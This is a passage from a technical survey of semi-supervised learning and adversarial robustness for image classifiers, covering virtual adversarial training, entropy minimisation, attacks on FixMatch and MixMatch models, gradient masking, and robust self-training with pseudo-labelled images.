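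### Why VAT needs an entropy penalty

The smoothness loss penalises differences between neighbouring predictions but not low confidence, so a model that gives every class the same probability everywhere has a smoothness loss of zero. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, Miyato and colleagues therefore add the entropy penalty of Grandvalet and Bengio. Entropy minimisation alone does not enforce smoothness, so it also benefits from being combined with VAT.

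The two penalties conflict somewhat, because the entropy penalty pushes predictions towards the saturated region, where VAT's search works worst. Neither penalty rules out a classifier that confidently assigns every image to one class. Shu and colleagues faced this risk when they continued training on the unlabelled collection without any labelled data. They added a penalty on the KL divergence between each new model's predictions and its predecessor's, so the classifier could change only gradually.

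The table shows error rates from the 2017 paper, in per cent, with two earlier consistency methods for comparison. The Π-model compares predictions for two randomly altered copies of an image, and temporal ensembling compares the current prediction with an average of past ones. "Altered" means training used small random shifts and, for CIFAR-10, horizontal flips.

| Method | Images | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
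|---|---|---|---|
| Π-model | unaltered | 16.55 | 5.43 |
| VAT | unaltered | 14.18 | 5.77 |
| VAT with entropy penalty | unaltered | 13.15 | 4.28 |
| Temporal ensembling | altered | 12.16 | 4.42 |
| VAT | altered | 11.36 | 5.42 |
| VAT with entropy penalty | altered | 10.55 | 3.86 |

The entropy penalty removed about 7% of VAT's errors on CIFAR-10 and more than a quarter of those on SVHN. VAT did worse than the older methods on SVHN until the penalty was added, which made it better than them.

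### Is the worst direction better than a random one?

Miyato and colleagues tested whether the search was worth the extra computation by replacing the computed perturbation with a random one of length ε. On a smaller network, the error rose from 14.87% to 18.56% on CIFAR-10 and from 6.83% to 8.41% on SVHN. On handwritten digits with 100 labels, it rose from 1.36% to 6.81%.

Random perturbations are much weaker because their expected loss depends on the Hessian's average eigenvalue, whereas VAT's depends on the largest. If the input in the linear example were a CIFAR image, replacing VAT's perturbation with a random one would reduce the expected loss from 0.28 to 0.28/3,072, or about 0.0001. Random directions also make the training gradient noisier, but this does not fully explain their weaker performance. In a test on fully labelled digits, averaging the gradient over nine random perturbations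 and tuning the weight α still gave worse results than VAT.

VAT also helps when every image has a label. On the full set of handwritten digits, the error was 1.11% without regularisation, 0.71% with ℓ2 adversarial training on the true labels, and 0.64% with VAT. On fully labelled CIFAR-10, VAT lowered the error from 6.67% to 5.81%.

### A comparison on equal terms

Papers on semi-supervised learning often compare a new method with published results from other networks and training procedures. Oliver and colleagues instead ran each method on the same network, a Wide ResNet, and gave each one, including the purely supervised baseline, 1,000 trials to tune its settings. These are the test errors in per cent:

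| Method | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 20.26 | 12.83 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 17.78 | 7.62 |
| Π-model | 16.37 | 7.19 |
| Mean Teacher | 15.87 | 5.65 |
| VAT | 13.86 | 5.63 |
| VAT with entropy penalty | 13.13 | 5.35 |

VAT was clearly the best single method on CIFAR-10 and tied with Mean Teacher on SVHN. The entropy penalty helped much less on SVHN than in the original experiments, and its gain of 0.28 points is close to the variation between runs. One reason may be that Oliver and colleagues gave the penalty a weight of only 0.06.

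Careful tuning also reduced the apparent value of unlabelled data, because much of the gain reported earlier came from a weak baseline. An earlier paper reported that the Π-model cut the CIFAR-10 error from 34.85% to 12.36%, but here the same method cut it from 20.26% to 16.37%.

Two alternatives that used no unlabelled images did about as well as VAT. A larger, heavily regularised network had an error of 13.4% using only the 4,000 labelled images. The Wide ResNet had an error of 12.09% when it was first trained on ImageNet, and 12.91% when that training left out the 252 ImageNet classes that resemble CIFAR-10 classes. Pretraining on ImageNet gave no convincing results on SVHN, so this approach depends on having a similar labelled dataset.

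### Unlabelled images from other classes

In the standard experiment, every unlabelled image belongs to one of the classes the model has to learn. Oliver and colleagues dropped this condition. They trained classifiers for the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class, and took the unlabelled images from four classes, some of which were not animals.

All the methods they studied got worse as the overlap between the labelled and unlabelled classes shrank, and the unlabelled images could leave a model less accurate than one trained without any. They did not retune the settings for this test, so better tuning might have reduced the damage. With VAT, the damage could arise because the smoothness loss keeps the boundary between cats and dogs away from photographs of lorries, which give no information about where that boundary should run. The entropy penalty then makes the model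 confident that each lorry is a particular animal.

This experiment had a flaw, according to He, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model*. If the total number of unlabelled images stays fixed, adding foreign ones also removes useful ones, and either change could cause the decline. They kept all the useful images and only added foreign ones. These are the accuracies in per cent:

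| Method | CIFAR-10, 100 labels: none added | All added | CIFAR-100, 1,000 labels: none added | All added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled data only | 61.7 | 61.7 | 42.2 | 42.2 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 67.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 41.3 |
| VAT | 71.0 | 63.9 | 44.6 | 40.3 |
| FixMatch | 61.2 | 36.5 | 44.1 | 17.6 |
| FreeMatch | 76.0 | 44.0 | 45.5 | 35.4 |

VAT lost most of its advantage on CIFAR-10 and fell below the supervised baseline on CIFAR-100, so foreign images harm it even when no useful images are missing. But it was far less fragile than FixMatch and FreeMatch, which assign hard labels to the foreign images. Images less similar to the task's own did more harm. When He and colleagues added handwritten digits to the CIFAR-10 task, VAT's accuracy dropped to between 56% and 58%.

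### VAT among later methods

VAT no longer ranks near the top in ordinary classification. *USB* (Wang, Chen et al., 2022) compared 14 semi-supervised methods on images, text and sound, using pre-trained networks. It left out CIFAR-10 and SVHN because the best methods already nearly matched fully supervised accuracy on them. VAT tied for twelfth place on images and, among the 12 methods tested in all three areas, came eighth on text and ninth on sound.

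VAT's results varied widely between tasks. In recognising spoken keywords with 50 labels, it had an error of 2.18%, compared with 6.80% for supervised training on the same labels and 2.12% for supervised training on every label. In classifying music by genre with 100 labels, it raised the error from 52.16% to 79.51%. Overall, it did worse than supervised training in eight of 28 settings.

Researchers still use VAT in larger methods. *CPDA* (2026), a method for transferring a time-series classifier to data from a new source, includes the smoothness loss to limit the effect of wrong pseudo-labels. *Geometry-Aware Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Automatic Modulation Recognition* (2026) uses the same Hessian argument to choose how to alter radio signals during training.

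### How VAT differs from a defence

VAT uses a search method from adversarial attacks, but its purpose is to lower the error on unaltered images. Miyato and colleagues chose the perturbation bound ε by clean validation accuracy, and the best value for CIFAR-10 produced images "on the verge of total corruption". A defence instead has to set ε to the largest perturbation the attacker is expected to use.

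The choice of norm also matters. VAT normally limits the ℓ2 norm of a perturbation, whereas many attacks limit the ℓ∞ norm. Changing every value in a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, more than three times the standard ℓ2 bound of 0.5. A model can therefore be smooth everywhere within that ℓ2 bound and still fail under the ℓ∞ attack.

VAT's search is also much weaker than a real attack. It estimates one direction from the curvature at the image and takes a single step, while PGD takes many. Miyato and colleagues found that a CIFAR-10 network trained with VAT misclassified far fewer perturbed images than one trained without it. But they created these images with virtual adversarial perturbations, which the network had been trained to resist, so the result is weak evidence of robustness to PGD. TRADES penalises almost the same divergence as VAT, but finds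 the perturbation with a multi-step attack within the attacker's bound.

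## Attacking models trained only to be confident

Training a classifier to be confident does not by itself make it resistant to attack. In the clearest test, Carmon and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on the 50,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images and used it to pseudo-label 500,000 similar images from 80 Million Tiny Images. They then trained a second network on all 550,000 images with ordinary cross-entropy. The second network reached 96.4% accuracy on clean images, slightly above the first network's 96.0%, but its accuracy fell to 0% under a PGD attack with the standard bound of 8/255.

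The attack took 40 steps from each of five random starting points. Carmon and colleagues had tuned it against a model trained by robust self-training, which adds adversarial examples, not against the pseudo-labelled network. The robust model kept 62.5% accuracy, so the attack could be withstood. Even an easier attack, with 20 smaller steps and no random start, left the pseudo-labelled network with only 0.3% accuracy. Poor pseudo-labels can't explain this failure, since they were good enough to raise clean accuracy.

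### Why confidence does not add distance

Suppose a two-class linear model has 100 inputs, each with a weight of 1, and the inputs of one image add up to 2. The logit w·x is then 2, and the model gives the first class a probability of 0.88. The decision boundary lies where the logit is zero. An attacker reaches it by lowering every input by 0.02, and no smaller ℓ∞ change is enough. In general, the ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is

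|w·x| / ‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Multiplying every weight by five multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by five, so the distance stays the same.

| | Original weights | Weights × 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 2 | 10 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.37 | 0.0005 |
| ℓ∞ distance to the boundary | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Logit after a perturbation of 0.03 | −1 | −5 |
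| Confidence in the wrong class | 73% | 99.3% |

The larger weights remove almost all the entropy, but the same perturbation still flips the label. The only difference under attack is that the model gives the wrong label a much higher probability than it did with the smaller weights.

The losses for pseudo-labels and sharpened targets also fall as the logits grow, so they encourage the same shortcut. A deep network can do this by enlarging the weights of its last layer. The problem is therefore separate from the abrupt changes between data points that Grandvalet and Bengio warned about in 2004, since a linear model can't produce those.

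### When the boundary does move

Weight decay limits how far a model can enlarge its logits. If the weights have a maximum size, the model has to lower its entropy by moving the boundary away from the data instead. In the linear case, Grandvalet and Bengio's theorem gives the boundary with the largest distance to the nearest example. But that distance is Euclidean, and a boundary far from every example in Euclidean distance can still be very close to one in ℓ∞ distance.

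Consider two tight clusters of CIFAR-sized images, one per class. One colour value is 0.3 above mid-grey in the first class and 0.3 below it in the second. The other 3,071 values differ much less, by 0.01 in each direction. We can compare the boundary that lies furthest from both clusters with one that uses only the strong value, giving both models weights of Euclidean length 10:

| | Boundary using all values | Boundary using the strong value only |
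|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance to each cluster | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0.013 | 0.19 |
| ℓ∞ distance to each cluster | 0.013 | 0.30 |

The entropy penalty is lower for the boundary that uses all the values, but an attacker with a bound of 8/255 (0.031) can push every image across it. The other boundary would withstand a perturbation almost ten times as large. Most of the Euclidean width of the gap between the clusters consists of thousands of faint differences, which an ℓ∞ attacker can erase all at once. Cross-entropy on true labels is also lower for the boundary that uses all the values, so ordinary supervised training is fragile for the same reason.

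In some problems, however, plain self-training does produce robustness. Carmon and colleagues prove this for two classes with Gaussian noise, where the classifier's weights are simply the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label of +1 or −1. Suppose there are 100,000 inputs, the class means are +1 and −1 in every input, the noise has a standard deviation of about 32, and the attacker can shift each input by 0.25. Their formula for the robust error gives these approximate accuracies:

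| Weights averaged from | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled examples | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 examples pseudo-labelled by that classifier | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

With ten examples, each weight should be 1 but has random noise with a standard deviation of 10. The noise is unrelated to the class, but an attacker can exploit every noisy weight. Averaging 1,000 pseudo-labelled examples removes most of the noise, even though about one label in six is wrong. The boundary then turns towards the correct direction, which is also robust in this model.

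Carmon and colleagues chose the Gaussian model so that there is a classifier with high clean and robust accuracy, and more data helps to find it. Their 0% result suggests that photographs are more like the example with 3,072 values, where a model can become more accurate and more confident by relying on patterns that an attacker can erase.

### Random alterations miss the dangerous direction

Consistency regularisation seems closer to a defence because it directly penalises changes in the prediction. But Ouali and colleagues point out that training with random noise or ordinary image alterations often leaves a model vulnerable in the direction its prediction is most sensitive to.

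In the model with 100 equal weights, moving each input up or down by 0.03 at random typically shifts the logit by about 0.3, because most of the changes cancel. An attacker with the same bound shifts it by 3. The KL divergence between the original and altered predictions is about 0.005 for a typical random change and 0.83 for the attack. A consistency loss measured on noisy copies would therefore be close to zero for this model, even though the attacker can fool it.

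FixMatch's strong alterations change an image far more than 8/255 allows, but researchers chose them to resemble variation that a classifier might meet naturally. An attacker can choose a pattern that no camera would produce. *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data* (Najafi, Maeda and colleagues, 2019) describes such attacks as forcing the learner into regions that the data distribution alone cannot reach. Unlabelled images provide no direct evidence about the right prediction in those regions.

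Their training objective makes the relation to pseudo-labelling exact. For an example z, it uses the loss

max over z′ of [ loss(z′) − γ · cost of moving from z to z′ ]

and, for an unlabelled image, it favours the labels for which this value is low. The constant γ acts as the price of a perturbation. With an infinite price, the best z′ is z itself, and if the method also commits fully to the label with the lowest loss, it becomes ordinary pseudo-labelling. Pseudo-labelling is thus the special case in which training allows for no attacker at all.

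A compromise is to search for difficult images among blends of real ones. In *Manifold Attack*, Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020) use gradient ascent to choose the blending proportions that most increase a training loss, whereas mixup draws them at random. They report better robustness to adversarial examples. However, the search covers only combinations of existing images, so it does not train the model on the pixel-by-pixel patterns an ℓ∞ attacker can use.

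### A one-step attack on MixMatch

Mixup encourages predictions to change linearly between two images, but that change can still be steep. Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang (2020), in *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization*, therefore added a penalty on steepness to MixMatch. The penalty is based on the change in the prediction divided by the size of the perturbation that caused it, for the perturbation that makes this ratio largest. The method estimates that perturbation with one power iteration, as VAT does.

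They attacked CIFAR-10 models with FGSM, the single-step attack, at two bounds. The table shows error rates in per cent. (The original caption calls the attack figures accuracies, but they rise with the perturbation and the text treats lower values as better, so they must be errors.)

| Method | Labels | No attack | Bound 0.007 | Bound 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 250 | 12.90 | 68.01 | 75.26 |
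| MixMatch with penalty | 250 | 9.47 | 55.24 | 63.67 |
| MixMatch | 1,000 | 8.73 | 53.68 | 63.67 |
| MixMatch with penalty | 1,000 | 7.59 | 47.72 | 57.64 |
| MixMatch | 4,000 | 6.29 | 57.73 | 67.55 |
| MixMatch with penalty | 4,000 | 5.44 | 53.55 | 61.69 |

Whenever FGSM makes a model misclassify an image, it proves that a harmful perturbation exists for that image. MixMatch is therefore certainly fragile, since more than half of the images fail at a bound of 0.007. If colour values run from 0 to 1, this bound is less than two of the 256 brightness levels, or under a quarter of the standard bound.

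A failed FGSM attack is much weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better search might still find a perturbation that works. The results at 0.07 give reason to suspect this, since the perturbation limit is ten times that at 0.007 but the errors rise by only 7 to 10 points. A single long step may overshoot the harmful region. The error at 0.07 could be close to 100% for both methods under the strongest possible attack.

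The penalty seems to help against this attack, and better clean accuracy explains only part of the gain. With 250 labels, the smaller attack adds 55 points of error to MixMatch and 46 to the version with the penalty. With 4,000 labels, the figures are 51 and 48, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Gyawali and colleagues measured these errors on the unlabelled images used in training, so the results may differ on new images. A multi-step attack could shrink the advantage or reverse it.

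### How saturated outputs can fake robustness

Very confident outputs can also cause gradient masking, which defeats even a multi-step attack. In the two-class linear model, if the image belongs to the first class, the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is (p − 1)w, which shrinks as p approaches 1. PGD uses only the sign of each component, so the gradient's size doesn't matter until the computer rounds it to zero.

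In standard 32-bit arithmetic, p rounds to exactly 1 once the logit exceeds about 17. The effect on PGD is abrupt:

| Weights multiplied by | Logit | Computed p − 1 | PGD with a bound of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −0.12 | succeeds |
| 5 | 10 | −0.00005 | succeeds |
| 20 | 40 | 0 | fails |

With the largest weights, the slight shift from the random start almost never moves the image to a point where the computed gradient is nonzero. An evaluation would therefore count the image as robust, although the boundary is still only 0.02 away.

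The simplest remedy is to compute the attack's loss from the logits instead of the probabilities. The gradient of the logit is w multiplied by the scaling factor, so it never vanishes, and its sign is the same in all three rows. With more than two classes, the attacker can use the difference between the logit of the true class and the highest other logit. AutoAttack's ratio loss, Square Attack and FAB also avoid the problem. FAB estimates the distance to the boundary by dividing the logit by the size of its gradient, which in the last row gives the correct distance, 40/2,000 = 0.02. An attacker can also compute perturbations on a less saturated network and try them on the target.

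Raising the perturbation bound to 0.5 also tests the attack. Every image can then become the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than chance. If the measured accuracy is higher than chance, the attack is failing.

A network with a separate logit for each class is harder to saturate in this way. Even when the top probability rounds to 1, the computer can still store a very small probability for another class, so the gradient stays above zero until the logits are roughly 90 to 100 apart. Mishra and colleagues measured logits between about −10 and 15 in a FreeMatch model, a gap of at most about 25. Semi-supervised training of this kind probably doesn't make a network confident enough to stop PGD completely.

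### Stronger attacks on semi-supervised models

Few published experiments attack these models with strong methods. The best figures come from papers that propose a defence and include an undefended model for comparison. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, tested FixMatch models with an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255. These are the accuracies in per cent:

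| Attack | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels | SVHN, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-100, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.08 | 97.40 | 59.72 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 0.01 | 6.70 | 0.34 |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.00 | 1.18 | 0.04 |
| PGD, 40 steps | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| AutoAttack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FixMatch combines confident pseudo-labels with strong augmentation, but its models still misclassified all or nearly all images under AutoAttack. Ordinary PGD was almost as effective on the two CIFAR datasets, so saturated outputs did little there to make the models look more robust than they were. On SVHN, a ten-step test would have made them look slightly robust. Carmon and colleagues also needed longer attacks on SVHN, where accuracy at 8/255 was still falling after 1,000 steps.

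*DAD++* (2023), which proposes filtering suspicious images at test time, provides further results for undefended models:

| Training | Data | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | CIFAR-10 | 93.36 | 0 | 0 |
| FixMatch | CIFAR-10 | 92.69 | 0 | 0 |
| FlexMatch | CIFAR-10 | 94.80 | 0 | 0 |
| FixMatch | SVHN | 94.52 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| FlexMatch | SVHN | 70.76 | 0.13 | 0 |

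The supervised network fails as completely as the semi-supervised ones, which fits the idea that they share the same weakness. The *DAD++* experiments also include SHOT, a method that adapts a trained network to new unlabelled images. SHOT minimises entropy with a balancing term and adds pseudo-labels, so it tests entropy minimisation more directly than FixMatch does. Across six transfers between datasets of office-object photographs and two between datasets of digits, clean accuracy ranged from 74.68% to 99.79%, and accuracy under each of the two attacks was 0% in every case.

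VAT is the most likely exception, because it trains against perturbations chosen to change the model's prediction. Miyato and colleagues found that its advantage on perturbed images also held when the perturbations came from a network trained without VAT, but they generated perturbations only with VAT's own method, which is a weak attack.

*Virtual Adversarial Ladder Networks For Semi-supervised Learning* (2017) compares VAT with ladder networks, which learn to reconstruct clean internal features from noisy ones, and with combinations of the two methods. On handwritten digits, VAT did better than the combinations against ℓ∞ adversarial examples. Against ℓ1 and ℓ2 examples, the combinations did best with only 50 or 100 labels. Training with VAT probably gives some resistance to small perturbations, but these experiments do not show how much would remain under AutoAttack.

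### Fog and rain are a different test

"Robustness" can also mean reliable performance in bad weather, with a blurred lens or in an unfamiliar city. Landgraf, Hillemann and Ulrich (2025), in *Rethinking Semi-supervised Segmentation Beyond Accuracy*, distinguish these corruptions and natural shifts from adversarial attacks. Fog may hide more of an image than an attack does, but it does not depend on the model's gradients, so a model can cope well with fog and still have zero accuracy under adversarial attack.

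UniMatchV2, a descendant of FixMatch, assigns a class to every pixel of a photograph. In tests on street scenes with artificial fog and rain, its accuracy was robust but its confidence was still unreliable. The same problem appeared in clear weather. With labels for one in 30 images, UniMatchV2 achieved an average overlap of 0.807 between predicted and true regions, compared with 0.788 for supervised training on the same labels. But the supervised model did better on the clear street scenes, at every number of labels tested, when the score combined this overlap with the quality of the model's confidence estimates. On Pascal VOC, a collection of more varied photographs, UniMatchV2 had the better combined score.

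In one street scene, the human annotators had left an area unlabelled. The supervised model's predictions there were noisy but appropriately uncertain, whereas UniMatchV2 predicted several people with low uncertainty.

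## Adversarial training on pseudo-labelled images

Pseudo-labels become useful against an attacker once training includes attacks. Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labelled images gave 0% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 62.5% with adversarial training. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, independently developed nearly the same method. The method works because adversarial training requires far more images than ordinary training, but guessed labels are good enough for most of them.

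### One algorithm with two losses

The method has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Use it to give every unlabelled image a hard pseudo-label. These labels stay fixed from then on.
3. Train a second classifier adversarially on the labelled and pseudo-labelled images together.

Carmon and colleagues call this robust self-training, and Uesato and colleagues call their version unsupervised adversarial training with fixed targets. The first classifier isn't robust to attack, but it doesn't need to be as long as nobody has tampered with the images it labels. It also has higher clean accuracy than a robust classifier would, so it labels the images more accurately.

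The two versions differ in the loss they use in the third step. Carmon and colleagues use the TRADES loss with β = 6, and Uesato and colleagues use the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues, both with the pseudo-label in place of a true label. If the pseudo-label for the cat photograph is "cat", and the altered photograph from the first section is the worst allowed perturbation, the TRADES loss is 0.41 + 6 × 0.42 = 2.93. The other loss is the cross-entropy on the altered photograph, which is 1.41. A wrong pseudo-label would leave the KL term in TRADES unchanged, but in the other loss it would misdirect the attack as well as the training.

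Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, tried both losses with the 500,000 extra images that Carmon and colleagues had collected. These are CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent, with robust accuracy measured by 20-step PGD at 8/255:

| Loss | Clean, labelled only | Clean, with extra images | Robust, labelled only | Robust, with extra images |
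|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.3 | 91.8 | 45.8 | 58.5 |
| TRADES | 84.0 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 63.1 |

The extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy with either loss. TRADES was still more robust than the other loss but less accurate on clean images.

Carmon and colleagues also limited the influence of the pseudo-labelled images by filling half of each batch with labelled ones. Over 39,000 steps, training used each labelled image about 100 times and each pseudo-labelled image about ten times.

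### Why robustness takes more examples

Adversarial training overfits more in robustness than in ordinary accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted almost every attack on its training images but only 47% of attacks on test images. It classified 87% of unmodified test images correctly, so it had learned to recognise new images but not to keep its predictions stable when those images changed slightly. Checking whether a prediction is stable doesn't require knowing the true class, which suggests that the extra training images needed for robustness don't need labels.

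Schmidt and colleagues studied the problem in the Gaussian model from the previous section. The d inputs of each example equal a fixed vector μ for one class and −μ for the other, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ. The classifier's weights θ are again the average of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. Its accuracies are

clean accuracy = Φ(A), robust accuracy = Φ(A − B)

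with A = μ·θ / (σ‖θ‖₂) and B = ε‖θ‖₁ / (σ‖θ‖₂).

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A measures how well the weights align with the true difference between the classes, and B is the damage an attacker can do by shifting every input feature by ε. A classifier with A = 1 is 84% accurate on clean data, but B can be far larger than 1 when there are many features.

In this model, Carmon and colleagues set ‖μ‖² = d and σ = (n₀d)^(1/4) so that about n₀ labelled examples are enough for useful clean accuracy. The table shows their bounds, with numbers for n₀ = 10, ε = 0.25 and a billion inputs.

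| Result | Number of examples | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Clean error of at most 1/3 | n₀ labelled | 10 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, all examples labelled | 4n₀ε²√(d/n₀) labelled | 25,000 |
| Robust error of at most 0.1%, few examples labelled | n₀ labelled and 288n₀ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled | 10 and 1.8 million |
| Robust error of about 1/2 for every learning method | up to n₀ε²√(d/n₀) / (8 log d) labelled | up to 37 |

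The last row is a version of the main theorem of Schmidt and colleagues. It covers every learning method, including neural networks, when μ is drawn at random. With 37 examples, the noise is so large that the best estimate of each entry of μ is typically only about 0.02 away from zero. An attacker who may shift each input by 0.25 can cancel all these estimated differences at once, so the learner can only guess the class.

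### Why the extra examples need no labels

Suppose a share e of the pseudo-labels is wrong. Multiplying an example by its pseudo-label gives μ plus noise if the label is right and −μ plus noise if it is wrong. The average over ñ examples is therefore about

(1 − 2e) μ + noise with standard deviation σ/√ñ in each input

Wrong labels shrink the signal without changing its direction. Scaling the weights does not change the classifier's decisions, so only the ratio of signal to noise matters, and averaging more examples reduces the noise as far as we like. Wrong labels therefore multiply the number of examples needed by 1/(1 − 2e)², where e is the fraction of labels that are wrong. This factor is 2.2 when 16% of the labels are wrong and 9 when a third are wrong.

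A pseudo-label depends on the noise in the example it describes, so the noise does not average out completely after it is multiplied by the label. But this dependence is only along one direction, that of the first classifier's weights, and Carmon and colleagues show that one direction out of so many has little effect on the result.

The constants in these bounds are very loose. If all entries of μ have the same size, the accuracy formula gives these approximate values for the billion-input case:

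| Training data | A | B | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 labelled | 1 | 20 | 84% | 0% |
| 5,600 labelled | 23 | 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 10 labelled, 12,000 pseudo-labelled | 23 | 20 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

So about 12,000 unlabelled examples are enough, rather than 1.8 million. Much of the difference is because the proof guarantees only that a sixth of the signal remains despite the wrong labels, whereas about two thirds remains in this case.

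Uesato and colleagues prove a similar theorem for a slightly easier version of the model, in which one labelled example is enough. The number of unlabelled examples must be at least a constant times ε²√d, which matches the fully supervised requirement up to that constant.

### Where the theory stops

The Gaussian results depend on the data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which every input value is either +1 or −1, much as most pixels in a scanned digit are almost black or almost white. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 removes any small perturbation, so it needs no more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy. In experiments on handwritten digits, this rounding greatly reduced the number of images needed for robust accuracy.

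The benefit of unlabelled data also depends on how the number of input dimensions compares with the number of examples. Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, analyse problems with far more examples than input dimensions, the opposite of the Gaussian case above. There, unlabelled examples can reduce the error by a constant factor, but the error does not fall any faster as the number of labelled examples grows. The large saving in labels therefore applies to problems with very many input dimensions and few examples. CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input dimensions and 50,000 labelled images, fits neither description well, so the case for using the method on photographs has to rest on experiments.

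### Results on photographs and house numbers

Carmon and colleagues compared their CIFAR-10 network with the published TRADES model, which uses a slightly larger network and no extra images. Their network had a clean accuracy of 89.7%, against 84.9% for TRADES, and a robust accuracy at 8/255 of 62.5%, against 55.4%, under their tuned PGD attack. Croce and Hein later tested both models with AutoAttack, a much more reliable test, and measured robust accuracies of 59.53% for Carmon and colleagues' network and 53.08% for TRADES. The gain in robust accuracy therefore shrank only slightly, from about seven points to about six and a half.

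When Carmon and colleagues trained their own network without the extra images, its robust accuracy peaked at 54.1% and then declined as training continued. With the extra images, it did not decline.

Stronger alterations to the labelled images did not have the same effect. Cutout raised the robust accuracy of an overfitted baseline from 47.5% to 51.2%, but with AutoAugment, a set of automatically chosen distortions, it was 47.4%. Both methods clearly improve ordinary training, so a technique that compensates for scarce images in ordinary training may do little in adversarial training.

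The SVHN experiment separates the value of extra images from the value of their labels. Carmon and colleagues trained on the core images with and without the dataset's extra set, and then hid the extra set's labels and replaced them with pseudo-labels. These are accuracies in per cent, with an attack bound of 4/255:

| Training data | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Core images only | 94.7 | 75.3 |
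| Core images and pseudo-labelled extra images | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| Core images and extra images with true labels | 97.5 | 86.4 |

The pseudo-labelled images raised robust accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for the fully labelled ones. But this was an easy test, because only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong. The perturbation bound was also half the usual 8/255, because training at 8/255 had given weak and inconsistent results.

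Uesato and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with fewer labels, using a 20-step attack at 8/255:

| Training data | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 4,000 labelled images | 32.5 |
| 4,000 labelled and 32,000 unlabelled images | 54.1 |
| 36,000 labelled images | 55.5 |

Training on the additional 32,000 images without their labels kept about 94% of the gain from training on them with labels. The method in the middle row used both fixed pseudo-labels and moving targets, so its result is not due to fixed pseudo-labels alone.

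The 20-step attack is also fairly weak. Uesato and colleagues' strongest model, a much deeper network trained on more data, had 63.65% accuracy under this attack but only 56.30% under their MultiTargeted attack, which tries to push each image towards every wrong class in turn and succeeds if any attempt does. All three figures in the table are therefore probably too high, but the gap between 32.5% and 54.1% is probably too large to be due to the weak attack.

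### How many labels can be wrong

To find out how accurate the pseudo-labels must be, Uesato and colleagues split 40,000 CIFAR-10 images in half. They trained labelling classifiers on 500 to 20,000 images from the first half, which gave pseudo-label error rates between 48% and 7%. They then adversarially trained a network on the second half, with true labels for 4,000 images and pseudo-labels for the other 16,000.

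Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%. With 48% wrong, the network's robust accuracy was still 6.3 points higher than that of the best network trained without the unlabelled images. In a second version of the experiment, giving half the images randomly chosen wrong labels lowered robust accuracy by less than ten points.

Ordinary training was much more sensitive to label errors. When the errors came from a weak labelling classifier, each additional percentage point of wrong labels reduced clean accuracy by 0.78 points. A network trained on another classifier's predictions mostly learns to reproduce them, including the mistakes.

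Uesato and colleagues explain the difference by splitting the robust error, much as TRADES does, into errors on clean images and errors that appear only under attack. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues misclassifies about 13% of clean test images and another 41% under attack, so most of its robust error comes from unstable predictions. Training on a cat image labelled "dog" teaches the network the wrong class, but it still teaches the network to give the same answer for slightly altered copies of that image.

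Carmon and colleagues also trained the labelling classifier on fewer labels. With 8,000 CIFAR-10 labels and about 542,000 unlabelled images, robust accuracy was about as high as with supervised training on all 50,000 labels. The experiment somewhat favoured the semi-supervised method, however, because they had selected most of the unlabelled images with a classifier trained on all the labels.

### Guarantees against every attack

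Withstanding attacks doesn't prove that a network is robust, so Carmon and colleagues also tested a second form of robust self-training that provides a guarantee, called certified robustness. It keeps the pseudo-labels but replaces the adversarial search with random noise. The network learns to give similar predictions for an image and for copies with Gaussian noise (standard deviation 0.25) added to each colour value.

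At test time, randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and predicts the most common class. If one class wins by a wide margin, a theorem by Cohen and colleagues gives an ℓ2 distance within which no perturbation can change the prediction. Carmon and colleagues estimated the margin from 10,000 noisy copies per image, and each guarantee has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

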